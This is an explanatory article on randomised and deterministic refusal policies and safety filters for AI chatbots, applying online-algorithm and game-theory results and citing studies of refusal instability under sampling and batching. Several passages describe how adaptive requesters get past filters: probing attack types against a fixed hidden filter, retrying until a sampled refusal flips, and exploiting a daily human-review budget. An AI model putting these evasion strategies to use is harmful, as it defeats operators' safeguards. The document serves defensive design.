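# Randomised and deterministic refusal policies against adversarial request sequences

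## What it means to randomise a refusal

AI systems that take requests from the public refuse some of them. A chatbot may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and many services also run a filter, a separate program that inspects each message and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The rule behind these decisions is a refusal policy. A deterministic policy always gives the same request the same verdict, while a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to chance. Computer scientists and game theorists have known for decades that chance can help against an opponent who knows the rules, because the opponent can work out in advance what a fixed rule will do but can't predict a random choice. Whether this advantage carries over to refusals depends on how much the requester can observe, how long a random choice stays in force, how many attempts the requester gets, and whether a single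 failure would be a disaster.

### Requests, policies and errors

A policy is a rule that decides whether to answer or refuse each request, based on that request and the history so far. It faces a request sequence, a series of requests that it must handle one at a time without seeing later ones. Some requests are forbidden and the rest are permitted, but they are not labelled, so any realistic policy makes mistakes. A breach is a forbidden request that the policy answers, and a false refusal is a permitted request that it refuses.

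*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design for commercial filters, which compute a risk score for a piece of text and let it through if the score is at or below a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text, and raising it lets more of both through. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells filters, but this trade-off is arithmetic and holds for any single score with a single cut-off. Only a better score can block more harmful text and let more harmless text through at the same time.

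A deterministic policy always gives the same decision for the same request and history. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, write such a policy as a sequence of functions $g_1, g_2, g_3, \dots$, where $g_i$ takes the first $i$ requests and returns the $i$-th answer. The earlier answers are not inputs because the earlier requests determine them. A randomised policy is a probability distribution over deterministic policies.

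Choosing a deterministic policy at random at the start is equivalent to tossing a coin at each request, which is how most people picture randomisation. Suppose someone tosses all the coins beforehand and writes the results on a tape. The requests and the tape then determine every decision, so each possible tape amounts to one deterministic policy, and choosing a tape at random amounts to choosing a policy at random.

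Under this definition, a refusal policy can be randomised in two ways. With a fresh draw, the system makes a new random draw for every request, so the same request sent twice may get two different verdicts. With a fixed hidden draw, the system draws once, keeps the result secret and uses it for many requests. The same request then gets the same verdict each time, but the requester cannot tell beforehand which verdict it will be.

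It also matters how one counts failures. Let $y_t = 1$ if request $t$ is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted, and let $a_t = 1$ if the policy answers it and 0 if it refuses. Any-breach loss is

$$\max_t \; y_t a_t,$$

which equals 1 as soon as a single forbidden request gets an answer. Total-error loss adds up every wrong decision:

$$\sum_t \big[\, y_t a_t + (1-y_t)(1-a_t) \,\big].$$

Any-breach loss suits a secret that does its damage the first time it gets out, such as a working recipe for a pathogen. Total-error loss suits problems like spam, where each mistake does about as much harm as the last. A policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any-breach loss, so this loss makes sense only alongside some limit on false refusals.

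For a randomised policy both losses are random quantities, and one usually looks at their expected values. A small case shows why the kind of draw and the kind of loss have to be considered together. Take two forbidden requests, both chosen in advance, and a policy that answers each with probability one half. If it draws afresh for each, the expected number of breaches is 1, and the chance of at least one breach is 3/4. If a single draw governs both requests, the expected number of breaches is still 1, but the chance of at least one is only 1/2. Total-error loss cannot tell these policies apart, while any-breach loss clearly favours the second. (A requester who sees the first verdict before choosing the second request is a harder opponent.)

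### Where chance enters

The most familiar source of randomness is the language model itself. A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, while at temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Refusals are generated the same way, so these random picks can affect them, and the first few picks matter most. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of the 91 refusals one small model produced under greedy decoding opened with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I". If the software picks a different opening,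 the model may answer the request instead.

An operator can also add randomness deliberately. One way is to pick at random from several filters. Another is to add noise to the risk score or, equivalently, to the threshold, which makes the verdict uncertain only for requests that score near the cut-off. A third is to send a random share of requests to a slower, more careful check, perhaps by a person. This check can change the verdict only if it happens before the answer is sent, since a later review may catch the requester but can't undo the breach.

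Training involves a less visible draw, because random numbers set a model's starting state and the order of its data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's weakness comes from this. They took 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 collections of data, and made two safety-trained models from each run, using the same examples in different orders. They then measured how often the 150 models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a refusal). Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts, compared with 0.811 for two models from different runs on the same data. A developer who releases a single model has in effect drawn one set of weaknesses from a range of possible ones, and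 every user meets that same set. The draw is hidden at first, but responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify the right pretraining run 98% of the time.

### Ten filters

In a simple case, the ten-filter example, forbidden requests come in ten attack types and the operator has ten filters. Filter 1 catches every type except type 1, filter 2 every type except type 2, and so on. Each filter also wrongly refuses 2% of permitted requests. Only one filter can run on each request.

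Running all ten filters and refusing whenever any of them flags a request would catch every forbidden request, but it could also refuse many more permitted ones. If each filter wrongly refuses a different 2% of permitted requests, the ten together refuse 20% of them, which would be too many for most services. If the filters' errors were statistically independent, the figure would be about 18%. It would stay at 2% only if all ten wrongly refused the same requests, and then the only remaining reason to run a single filter would be to save computation.

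An operator who applies one filter to each request still has to choose which filter to use. Always using filter 4 is a deterministic policy, and so is cycling through the filters in order, since anyone who can count the requests knows which filter comes next. Rolling a ten-sided die for every request is a fresh draw. Rolling it once at installation and keeping the result secret is a fixed hidden draw. A secret table that assigns a filter to every possible wording of a request is also a fixed hidden draw, so a repeated message gets the same filter, while a reworded one may get another. All of these policies wrongly refuse about 2% of ordinary traffic, so they differ in how well they hold up against someone looking for a gap in the filters.

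In practice, the gaps overlap. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, when a jailbreak prompt got past one model at least nine times in ten, it did the same to a model from another training run on the same data 60.9% of the time. Those were small chat models, not purpose-built filters, but the overlap is large enough to matter, because choosing among filters, randomly or otherwise, does not help against a request that gets past all of them.

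### Refusals that are already random

Many language models already refuse partly at random, though nobody decided that they should. In the most direct measurement of this, *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model received every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

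Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts flipped. A prompt counted as flipped if one of its 20 responses was labelled differently from the others, so a single change from refusal to a hedged, partial answer was enough. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average share of flipped prompts fell from 24.9% to 17.8% with partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% with partial answers counted as refusals. Some of the remaining variation may also come from the labelling, since keeping only the responses on which two judges agreed lowered the three-label figure from 26.8% to 17.5%. So roughly one harmful prompt in nine drew full compliance on some tries and a refusal or partial answer on others, which is still a lot given that safety tests commonly try each prompt only once.

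Raising the temperature made verdicts slightly less consistent. At temperature zero, a single response agreed with the majority verdict over the five seeds 97.7% of the time; at temperature 1.0, this fell to 94.2%. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeated about 90 prompts many times on four models, including the commercial model GPT-4o, and found that for three of them the average failure rate barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. The fourth failed less often at the higher temperature, but most of its failures at temperature zero were gibberish. The two results are compatible, because a higher temperature can make the verdict on a given prompt less predictable without much changing how many prompts get through overall.

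More surprisingly, temperature zero does not remove the flips. Larsen still saw them on 5 to 12% of prompts, although greedy decoding involves no random draw. They occur because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that the software serving a model processes many requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example with one fixed prompt and greedy decoding in five batch settings. Four outputs were identical, and the fifth diverged from them at the 58th token.

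The rate at which such accidents turn a refusal into an answer is less certain. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12 to 58% of greedy responses were identical from one run to the next, but most differences were in wording, and the verdict changed in just 1.0 to 4.3% of cases. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) checked 63 apparent flips by hand and judged only 17 genuine, which put the rate for three small models at about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had misread. Larsen's count is bound to be higher, because it includes partial answers and registers a change if any of five runs differed. The lower figures are probably the better guide to outright switches at temperature zero.

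Nor is inconsistency peculiar to small open models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark covering sixteen deployed configurations, also reports refusals that varied between runs.

The randomness in a chatbot's sampling doesn't amount to a useful randomised policy, because nobody chose the probabilities. In the ten-filter example, the operator chooses them and can make sure that every attack type sometimes meets a filter able to catch it. Larsen found that the most unstable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, while prompts with plainly dangerous words got steadier refusals. Sampling varies the outcome most where the model happens to be about as likely to answer as to refuse. It gives no protection against a forbidden request that the model always answers. When the model nearly always refuses a request, sampling mainly produces an occasional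 answer, which a requester who can retry may eventually get.

The operator does not fully control this randomness either. The requester can set the temperature on an open model. Flips from batching depend on what other users are sending, and a software change can eliminate them. When Kadadekar re-ran 55 suspect cases, 22 flipped under the standard program and none flipped under a version whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch.

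Howard and colleagues treat accidental randomness in refusals as a fault to repair. At temperature 2.0, far above ordinary settings, they drew ten responses to each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding. Across seven open models, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. (The test covers only prompts the model refused under greedy decoding, so it can detect refusals lost through sampling but not any gained.) To fix this, their system first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If the greedy reply is a refusal, the user gets that reply. Otherwise the system discards the trial tokens and samples a response at the high temperature. This cut the range to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The refusal decision becomes nearly deterministic while the text of other responses stays random,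 but a forbidden request that the model answers under greedy decoding gets no added protection.

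## Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Picking a filter at random for each request protects the ten-filter operator only while the requester lacks some piece of information. A requester may know the policy, meaning which filters exist, what each one misses and how likely the operator is to pick each. A requester may also see past draws, or at least the verdicts that followed from them, and might see the draw that will decide the next request before sending it.

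In the theory of online algorithms, which studies policies that face one request at a time, an adversary is a requester who wants the policy to do badly. The theory assumes that every adversary knows the policy but cannot see the current draw. If the adversary could see it, randomising would not help: when the die showed 7, the adversary would send an attack of type 7, which filter 7 misses. Adversaries therefore differ only in what they may learn about the past.

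### Three adversaries

Ben-David and colleagues, in work they first presented in 1990, distinguish three cases:

- An oblivious adversary knows the policy but has to write down the whole request sequence before the policy makes its first decision.
- An adaptive online adversary chooses each request after seeing the policy's earlier decisions. It also has to decide each request itself, on the spot, before the policy's verdict comes back.
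- An adaptive offline adversary chooses requests in the same way but makes its own decisions at the end, with the whole sequence in view.

An adversary decides whether to refuse each of its own requests so that its cost can be compared with the policy's. The competitive ratio is the policy's cost divided by the adversary's in the worst case. Oblivious and adaptive offline adversaries decide with hindsight and incur the lowest possible cost. An adaptive online adversary decides without hindsight, so its cost is usually higher and the policy's competitive ratio is lower. Both adaptive adversaries have the same information about the policy, so anyone who only counts errors can treat them as one.

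Published definitions differ on how much an adaptive adversary sees. *Online Payment Network Design* (2019), which studies a network that accepts or rejects transactions, lets the adaptive offline adversary know the policy's randomness. In Ben-David and colleagues' formal definition, the next request depends only on the policy's earlier answers. Borodin and Pankratov (2019), in *Online Algorithms*, likewise let the adversary see decisions but not the random bits behind them. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a stronger adversary that also sees coin flips the system has made but not yet revealed, though not future ones.

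In the ten-filter example, this hardly matters with fresh draws, because the last draw carries no information about the next. It matters a great deal with a fixed hidden draw, because a requester who can see the draw knows the gap at once, while one who sees only verdicts has to find it by trial.

Against a deterministic policy, all these adversaries are equally strong. An adversary who knows the policy can compute its decisions in advance, so observing them provides no new information.

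The realistic choice of adversary depends on whether decisions influence later requests. Borodin and Pankratov give the example of someone deciding whether to rent or buy skis. The choice doesn't affect the weather, so an oblivious adversary is the right model. A person typing into a chatbot sees every refusal and can react to it, so an adaptive adversary is the natural default. The oblivious model fits when someone runs a fixed list of prompts in bulk and reads the results only at the end.

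A fixed list of requests can still produce adaptive behaviour. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can leak its random choices to an adversary who has committed to every move in advance, when different random outcomes use up different numbers of those moves. Suppose a script works down a list, sending the next rewording after a refusal and skipping to a new topic after an answer. The list is fixed, but the script's position in it depends on earlier verdicts, so later requests depend on earlier random draws.

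### Refusal as a request-answer game

Ben-David and colleagues prove their results for what they call a request-answer game. It has a set $R$ of possible requests, a finite set $A$ of possible answers and, for every length $n$, a cost function

$$f_n : R^n \times A^n \to \mathbb{R} \cup \{\infty\},$$

which puts a price on $n$ requests together with the $n$ answers to them. The adversary makes a request, the policy answers, and they continue until the adversary stops. The best cost in hindsight for a request sequence $r$ is

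$$\mathrm{OPT}(r) = \min_{a \in A^n} f_n(r, a).$$

A policy has competitive ratio $c$ if, for some constant $e$, its cost is at most $c \cdot \mathrm{OPT}(r) + e$ on every request sequence $r$. If the policy is randomised, the bound compares expected costs, whether or not the adversary reacts to the policy.

Refusal fits this framework, with requests as the messages and $A = \{\text{answer}, \text{refuse}\}$. The cost function can be total-error loss. It can also be any-breach loss, because it may depend on the whole record and need not be a sum over requests. An operator can assign the infinite value to any record with more than, say, twenty false refusals, which rules out the policy of refusing everything.

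### Why chance fails against the strongest adversary

Ben-David and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.1 that if some randomised policy has competitive ratio $c$ against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic policy also has ratio $c$. They treat the game like chess, in which both players see every move.

1. A position consists of the requests and answers so far. Call it lost if the policy's cost already exceeds $c \cdot \mathrm{OPT}(r) + e$. Call it doomed if the requester has a plan that reaches a lost position within some fixed number of further requests, whatever the policy answers.
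2. The empty starting position is not doomed. If it were, the requester's plan would push every deterministic policy over the limit. A randomised policy is a lottery over deterministic policies, so the plan would beat every ticket in the lottery and therefore beat the average. But the theorem assumes a randomised policy that stays within the limit on average.
3. From a position that is not doomed, every request leaves the policy at least one answer that leads to another position that is not doomed. Suppose instead that, after some request, every answer led to a doomed position. Each of those positions would have its own maximum number of steps to a loss. With finitely many answers, one of these numbers is the largest, so the requester could force a loss within that many steps plus one. The position would have been doomed all along.
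4. A deterministic policy can therefore begin at a position that is not doomed and always pick an answer that keeps it that way. It never reaches a lost position, so it has ratio $c$.

Step 2 relies on the adversary seeing past decisions, because the plan's next request may depend on earlier answers. An oblivious adversary has committed to one list of requests, so it cannot carry out such a plan.

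Suppose a randomised policy $G$ has ratio $c$ against adaptive online adversaries, and a possibly different randomised policy $H$ has ratio $d$ against oblivious adversaries. Then, by Theorem 2.2, $G$ has a ratio of at most $cd$ against adaptive offline adversaries.

To see why, take any adaptive offline adversary and make it decide its own requests on the spot, by running $H$ with private coins. This turns it into an adaptive online adversary, so $G$ costs at most $c$ times as much as $H$. The requests react to $G$'s answers but never to $H$'s coins, so for $H$ the sequence might as well be fixed in advance, and $H$ costs at most $d$ times the hindsight optimum. Multiplying the two factors gives $cd$. (The additive constants carry through in the same way.)

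By Theorem 2.1, there is then a deterministic policy with a ratio of at most $cd$. We can also use $G$ as $H$, because a guarantee against adaptive online adversaries also holds against oblivious ones. So if a randomised policy has ratio 3 against adaptive online adversaries, some deterministic policy has a ratio of at most 9 against all adversaries.

### How large the gap can be

Randomisation can help greatly against an oblivious adversary, and the standard example is paging. A computer has a small, fast memory, the cache, with room for $K$ pages. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache, the computer must fetch it, which counts as one fault, and remove another page to make room. The paging policy decides which page to remove.

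No deterministic policy has a competitive ratio below $K$. The adversary needs only $K+1$ different pages and always requests the one missing from the cache, so the policy must fetch a page on every request. A policy that knew the whole sequence in advance would evict the page whose next request is furthest ahead, and would fetch at most one page in every $K$ requests.

*Competitive Paging Algorithms* describes a randomised policy that does much better. It marks each page when a request for it arrives, and when it needs room it throws out a random unmarked page. Once every page has a mark, it wipes the marks and starts again. Its ratio against an oblivious adversary is at most $2H_K$, where $H_K$ is the $K$-th harmonic number,

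$$H_K = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K},$$

which grows only as fast as the logarithm of $K$. More complicated policies reach $H_K$ itself, according to *On-Line Paging against Adversarially Biased Random Inputs*. For a cache of 100 pages, the best deterministic ratio is 100 and the best randomised ratio is about 5.2.

No policy can achieve a competitive ratio below $H_K$. Borodin and Pankratov prove this by drawing each request at random from $K+1$ pages. Once the cache is full, each request misses with probability $1/(K+1)$, whatever the policy does. On average, $(K+1)H_K$ requests come before the first request for the last unseen page. Over that stretch the policy misses about $H_K$ times, while an optimal policy that knew the sequence in advance would miss about once. Since every policy does this badly on average over random sequences, each policy must do at least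 as badly on some particular sequence, which an oblivious adversary can choose.

The advantage of randomisation depends on the adversary not knowing what is in the cache. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem to two pages and a cache with room for one, where a coin toss after every miss decides which page to keep. An oblivious adversary causes a miss on all $n$ requests with probability only $1/2^n$, while an adaptive one always does.

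Against an adaptive adversary, random choices can do worse than a deterministic rule. The simplest randomised paging policy throws out a page picked at random from the whole cache. Ben-David and colleagues report that an adaptive offline adversary can force this policy to a competitive ratio of $K H_K$, about 519 for a cache of 100 pages. The standard deterministic rule of throwing out the least recently used page has a ratio of at most 100 for the same cache.

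Borodin and Pankratov analyse a packing problem that resembles refusal more closely than paging does. Items of different weights arrive one by one, and the policy must accept or reject each before seeing the next. The goal is to accept as much total weight as possible without exceeding a capacity $W$.

A deterministic policy can do arbitrarily badly. The adversary offers tiny items until the policy accepts one, then offers an item just too heavy to fit beside it. If the policy never accepts a tiny item, it ends up with nothing.

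A single coin toss at the start fixes this against an oblivious adversary. On heads the policy accepts everything that fits, and on tails it waits for one item that weighs at least $W/2$. The policy's expected total is then at least a quarter of the best possible. The toss is hidden, but an adaptive adversary can infer the result from the policy's first decision. If the policy accepts the first tiny item, the adversary sends the heavy one, and if the policy rejects it, the adversary stops.

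At the other extreme, chance gives no advantage in some problems, even against an oblivious adversary. Borodin and Pankratov's example is a trader who must exchange a sum of money over several days at shifting rates. Instead of picking a day at random, the trader can exchange a fixed fraction each day and be certain of getting the average result that random picking would give. Refusals are harder to divide because, although a chatbot can give part of a dangerous recipe, the harm need not be proportional to how much it gives.

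### What carries over to refusals

Theorem 2.1 requires a finite set of answers, and a refusal policy meets this requirement because it has only two. Two other features of the theory limit what it implies for refusals.

The theorem proves that a good deterministic policy exists but does not give a way to find it. Ben-David and colleagues show how to construct one for many practical problems. They also cite a 1991 result by Deng and Mahajan that, in one game, a computer can run a randomised policy with ratio 1 but cannot run any deterministic policy with a finite ratio. For refusals, the deterministic policy shown to exist may be one that judges every message correctly, which exists as a mathematical function but which nobody can write down.

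Randomising can still help the ten-filter operator against an adaptive adversary without contradicting the theorem. Step 3 of the proof finds a safe answer for each request, which the policy can use because it sees the request in full. The ten-filter operator has to choose a filter without knowing the attack type. Operator and requester in effect move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player has good reason to randomise however closely the opponent has watched the earlier rounds.

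The competitive ratio is also a poor measure of refusals. The best policy in hindsight makes no errors, because it answers every permitted request and refuses every forbidden one. The constant $e$ allows for a limited number of errors, but a policy whose errors keep growing with the length of the sequence has no finite ratio. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish a filter that misses one attack in ten from one that misses them all. This is why theorists often judge such policies by a mistake bound, the largest number of errors that an adversary can force over a given number of requests.

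### Ten filters and 1,000 forbidden requests

Suppose a requester sends the ten-filter system 1,000 forbidden requests and can choose the attack type of each. Every error is then a breach, so total-error loss equals the number of breaches. The table gives the average number of breaches the requester can achieve.

| How the operator picks the filter | Requester fixes the list in advance | Requester sees each verdict | Requester also sees the current draw |
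|---|---|---|---|
| Always filter 4, or filters 1 to 10 in turn | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A fresh roll for every request | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One hidden roll, kept throughout | 100 | 995.5 | 1,000 |

A known filter or rotation lets every attack through, with or without feedback.

When the filter is chosen at random again for each request, every request has a one-in-ten chance of being checked by the filter that misses it, regardless of its type or what happened before. The average number of misses is therefore 100 for every strategy, and an adaptive adversary gains nothing by observing earlier results.

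With one hidden roll, a requester who has fixed the list in advance also averages 100 breaches, because each request still has a one-in-ten chance of matching the hidden gap. Reusing the roll makes the outcomes correlated, but correlation doesn't change the average total. An adaptive requester tries type 1, then type 2, until something gets through. The gap is equally likely to be any of the ten types, so the search meets between zero and nine refusals, 4.5 on average. The requester then repeats the successful type, and every remaining request is a breach. The average is 995.5 breaches out of 1,000, barely fewer than if the gap were not secret. Redrawing the hidden filter from time to time would limit the damage.

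The requester with a fixed list averages 100 breaches under both policies, but the risks differ. With fresh rolls, the number of breaches usually falls between 80 and 120. With one hidden roll, it depends on the list. A list with 100 attacks of each type gets exactly 100 through, while a list made up only of type 4 has a 90% chance of getting none through and a 10% chance of getting all 1,000 through. An operator who could survive 120 breaches but not 1,000 should prefer fresh rolls even against an oblivious requester.

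Hutter and Poland (2005) describe the same difference in general terms in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*. With a single initial draw, they can guarantee only that the chance of losing $k$ times the expected amount is at most $1/k$. The list of type 4 attacks reaches this limit exactly, since it causes ten times the average loss with probability one in ten. With independent draws, the chance of a loss far above the average shrinks exponentially.

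### Draws that leave a trace

Hutter and Poland also prove a condition under which an adaptive adversary is no stronger than an oblivious one. The loss at each step must depend only on the requests so far and on a draw that the policy makes for that step alone, independently of all its other draws. Past draws then neither help to predict later ones nor affect later losses. The adversary's best continuation is the same whatever the earlier draws were, so it could choose all its requests in advance and do just as well. Fresh rolls in the ten-filter example meet this condition.

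A policy that keeps reusing one hidden random draw can do much worse against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (Li and Tewari, 2016) shows this in a repeated game. The player picks a random subset of past rounds and makes the move that would have done best in them. In one version the player tosses new coins every round, and in the other the player reuses a single string of coin tosses. Regret is the amount by which the player falls short of the best single move in hindsight. Against oblivious opponents, regret in both versions grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Against an adaptive opponent, the version with new coins keeps this guarantee, but the version with reused coins can suffer regret in proportion to the number of rounds.

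Fresh draws can also fail the condition if a decision has lasting effects. The paging policy makes a new random choice at every miss, but the result stays in the cache, where the adversary can exploit it with the next request. The same limit applies to a policy that learns from its own verdicts. Hutter and Poland's proof requires the policy to learn after each step how every option would have performed. If it learns only about the option it chose, its past draws affect its later decisions, and the proof no longer applies.

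*Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg, 2026) shows how an adaptive adversary can exploit such lasting effects in resource sharing. In its setting, goods arrive one batch at a time, and the policy must immediately divide each batch among the recipients eligible for it. Water-filling is the deterministic rule that always gives to whichever eligible recipient has least.

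In one example, a policy must divide two units of goods between two recipients, and it succeeds only if both end up with more than half a unit. Both recipients are eligible for the first unit to arrive, but only one is eligible for the second. Water-filling splits the first unit evenly, so the recipient who is not eligible for the second ends up with exactly half a unit, and the policy fails. A randomised policy instead picks a favourite by coin toss and gives it three quarters of the first unit. If the second unit then goes to the other recipient, both have enough. An oblivious adversary cannot tell who the favourite will be, so this policy succeeds at least half the time whenever success is possible.

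An adaptive adversary eliminates this advantage. However the policy divides the first unit, one recipient gets at most half of it. The adversary sees which recipient this is and offers the second unit only to the other. Banerjee and colleagues prove more generally that, against an adaptive adversary, no randomised policy has a better worst-case guarantee than water-filling, for any measure of success that never improves when goods move from a recipient with less to one with more.

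The same pattern appears in different problems. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) studies algorithms that must produce new sentences of an unknown language as an adversary reveals examples of it. Randomisation raises the best guaranteed coverage of the language to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, against an oblivious adversary, but does not help against an adversary who can react to the random draws.

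Randomisation can help even when the adversary is only partly oblivious. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (2026) gives a randomised method for exploring an unknown network. Its guarantee holds even if the adversary adapts freely up to a certain stopping time, provided the adversary commits before each move to whether that time has come.

A budget can create lasting effects of this kind in a refusal system. Suppose an operator has enough staff for 50 human checks a day and assigns them to incoming requests at random until they run out. Each assignment uses fresh randomness but leaves one fewer check for the rest of the day. A requester who can tell from the delay which requests went to a person could send harmless messages until 50 have been delayed, then send the forbidden request. Checking every request with the same fixed probability would prevent this, but the operator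 could no longer be sure of staying within 50 checks a day.

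## When the requester has one attempt

Suppose the requester can send only one forbidden request, perhaps because a refusal closes the account. A fresh draw and a fixed hidden draw are then equivalent, since the operator uses the draw only once. Any-breach loss and total-error loss also agree, since the request either gets through or doesn't. The operator chooses a filter, the requester chooses an attack type, and neither sees the other's choice first.

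### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

The requester wants a breach and the operator wants to prevent it, so we can model their interaction as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The game is fully described by the probability $d(f,t)$ that filter $f$ catches an attack of type $t$, for each pairing of filter and attack type. Choosing one filter with certainty is a pure strategy, while a randomised policy, which picks filter $f$ with probability $p_f$, is a mixed strategy.

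A requester who knows the probabilities but not the draw will send whichever type has the lowest average detection rate. The operator should therefore choose the probabilities that make this lowest rate as high as possible, which gives

$$\max_p \min_t \sum_f p_f \, d(f,t).$$

The requester can randomise too, sending type $t$ with probability $q_t$. If the operator knows these probabilities and responds with the best filter, the detection rate is at least

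$$\min_q \max_f \sum_t q_t \, d(f,t).$$

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which establishes that these two numbers are equal in any zero-sum game with finitely many choices on each side. The number they share is called the value of the game. An operator who plays the best mix can publish its probabilities without lowering the guaranteed detection rate.

In the ten-filter example, an operator who picks the filter with a fair ten-sided die catches each attack type with probability 0.9. If the requester knows which filter will run, they can send the type it misses and get through every time. Uneven probabilities do worse than the fair die, because some filter then runs more than a tenth of the time and the requester can send the type it misses. The requester can also guarantee a one-in-ten chance of getting through, without knowing the operator's probabilities, by choosing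 the attack type with a fair die, so the value of the game is 0.9.

Equal probabilities are best only when breaches of all ten types do equal harm. If a type 1 breach does twice as much harm as any other, the operator should run filter 1 with probability 1/19 and each of the others with probability 2/19. The expected harm is then 2/19, or about 0.11, of the harm from an ordinary breach, whichever type the requester sends. With equal probabilities, it would be 0.2 for a type 1 request.

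### Two filters with unequal detection rates

Real filters rarely catch everything outside a single gap. Suppose the operator has two imperfect ones, with these detection rates:

| | Attack type 1 | Attack type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Filter B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An operator who always runs A can count on catching only 0.2 of attacks, because the requester will send type 2. Always running B guarantees 0.3. If the operator runs A with probability $p$, the detection rates are

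$$\text{type 1: } 0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p,$$
$$\text{type 2: } 0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.6p.$$

Raising $p$ increases the detection rate for type 1 and decreases it for type 2, so the lower of the two rates is highest when they are equal. Both rates are 0.55 at $p = 5/12$. The operator can't guarantee a higher rate, because if the requester chooses between the two types by tossing a fair coin, either filter detects the request with probability 0.55.

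On a test set with equal numbers of both attack types, A, B and every mix of the two each catch 55% of attacks. Mixing removes the weak spot that a requester could exploit but doesn't improve average accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show the benefit.

With more filters and attack types, linear programming can find the probabilities that maximise $v$, the lowest average detection rate of any attack type. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this method to image classifiers, using existing defences and attacks as the two players' choices. The guarantee covers only the attacks in the table, so a new type that every filter misses would get through every time, however high $v$ is.

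### What the gain depends on

The requester must respond to the probabilities and not to the draw itself. In the two-filter game, a requester who sees that A is running sends type 2, and one who sees B sends type 1. The average detection rate is then $0.2p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is never more than the 0.3 that B achieves alone. The same holds for any set of filters, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it:

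$$\sum_f p_f \min_t d(f,t) \;\le\; \max_f \min_t d(f,t).$$

At $p = 5/12$ the detection rate falls to about 0.26, so an operator who can't keep the draw secret should run filter B.

There must also be a reason not to run every filter. Suppose the operator runs both A and B and refuses if either flags the request. If their errors are independent, type 1 escapes both with probability $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$ and type 2 with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so the pair catches at least 0.84 of attacks. Even without independence, the rate can't fall below 0.8, because A alone catches 0.9 of type 1 and B alone catches 0.8 of type 2. Both rates are far better than 0.55. Running both filters takes twice the computation and, if each wrongly refuses 2% of permitted requests, produces up to 4% false refusals.

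Picking one filter at random thus saves computing power. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the same appeal for image classifiers, where random selection is an alternative to running a whole group of classifiers when computing power is limited. How the operator combines the filters' verdicts also matters. Their paper includes an example in which averaging two classifiers' scores produces a classifier that is easier to fool than either. A random choice between classifiers is never more vulnerable than the worst of them.

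Finally, mixing helps only if the filters are weak on different types of request. Suppose the operator replaces B with a filter C that catches 0.8 of type 1 and 0.3 of type 2. A and C are both weak on type 2, so every mix of them catches between 0.2 and 0.3 of it, and the best policy is to run C alone.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this condition into a formula. For a given input, they add up the probabilities of all the classifiers in the mix that an attacker could fool individually, then subtract the largest total probability of classifiers that a single attack can fool at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap. The mix's error rate under attack equals the average of its members' error rates under attack, minus the matching penny gap averaged over inputs.

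In the ten-filter example, a requester could beat each filter on its own, so the total is 1. A single attack beats only one filter, which is used with probability 0.1. The gap is 0.9, and the mix's error rate is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. By the same formula, mixing is worthwhile exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the average member's error rate and the best member's. A weak filter can therefore make a mix worse than the best single filter, even if the weak filter's blind spots are unusual.

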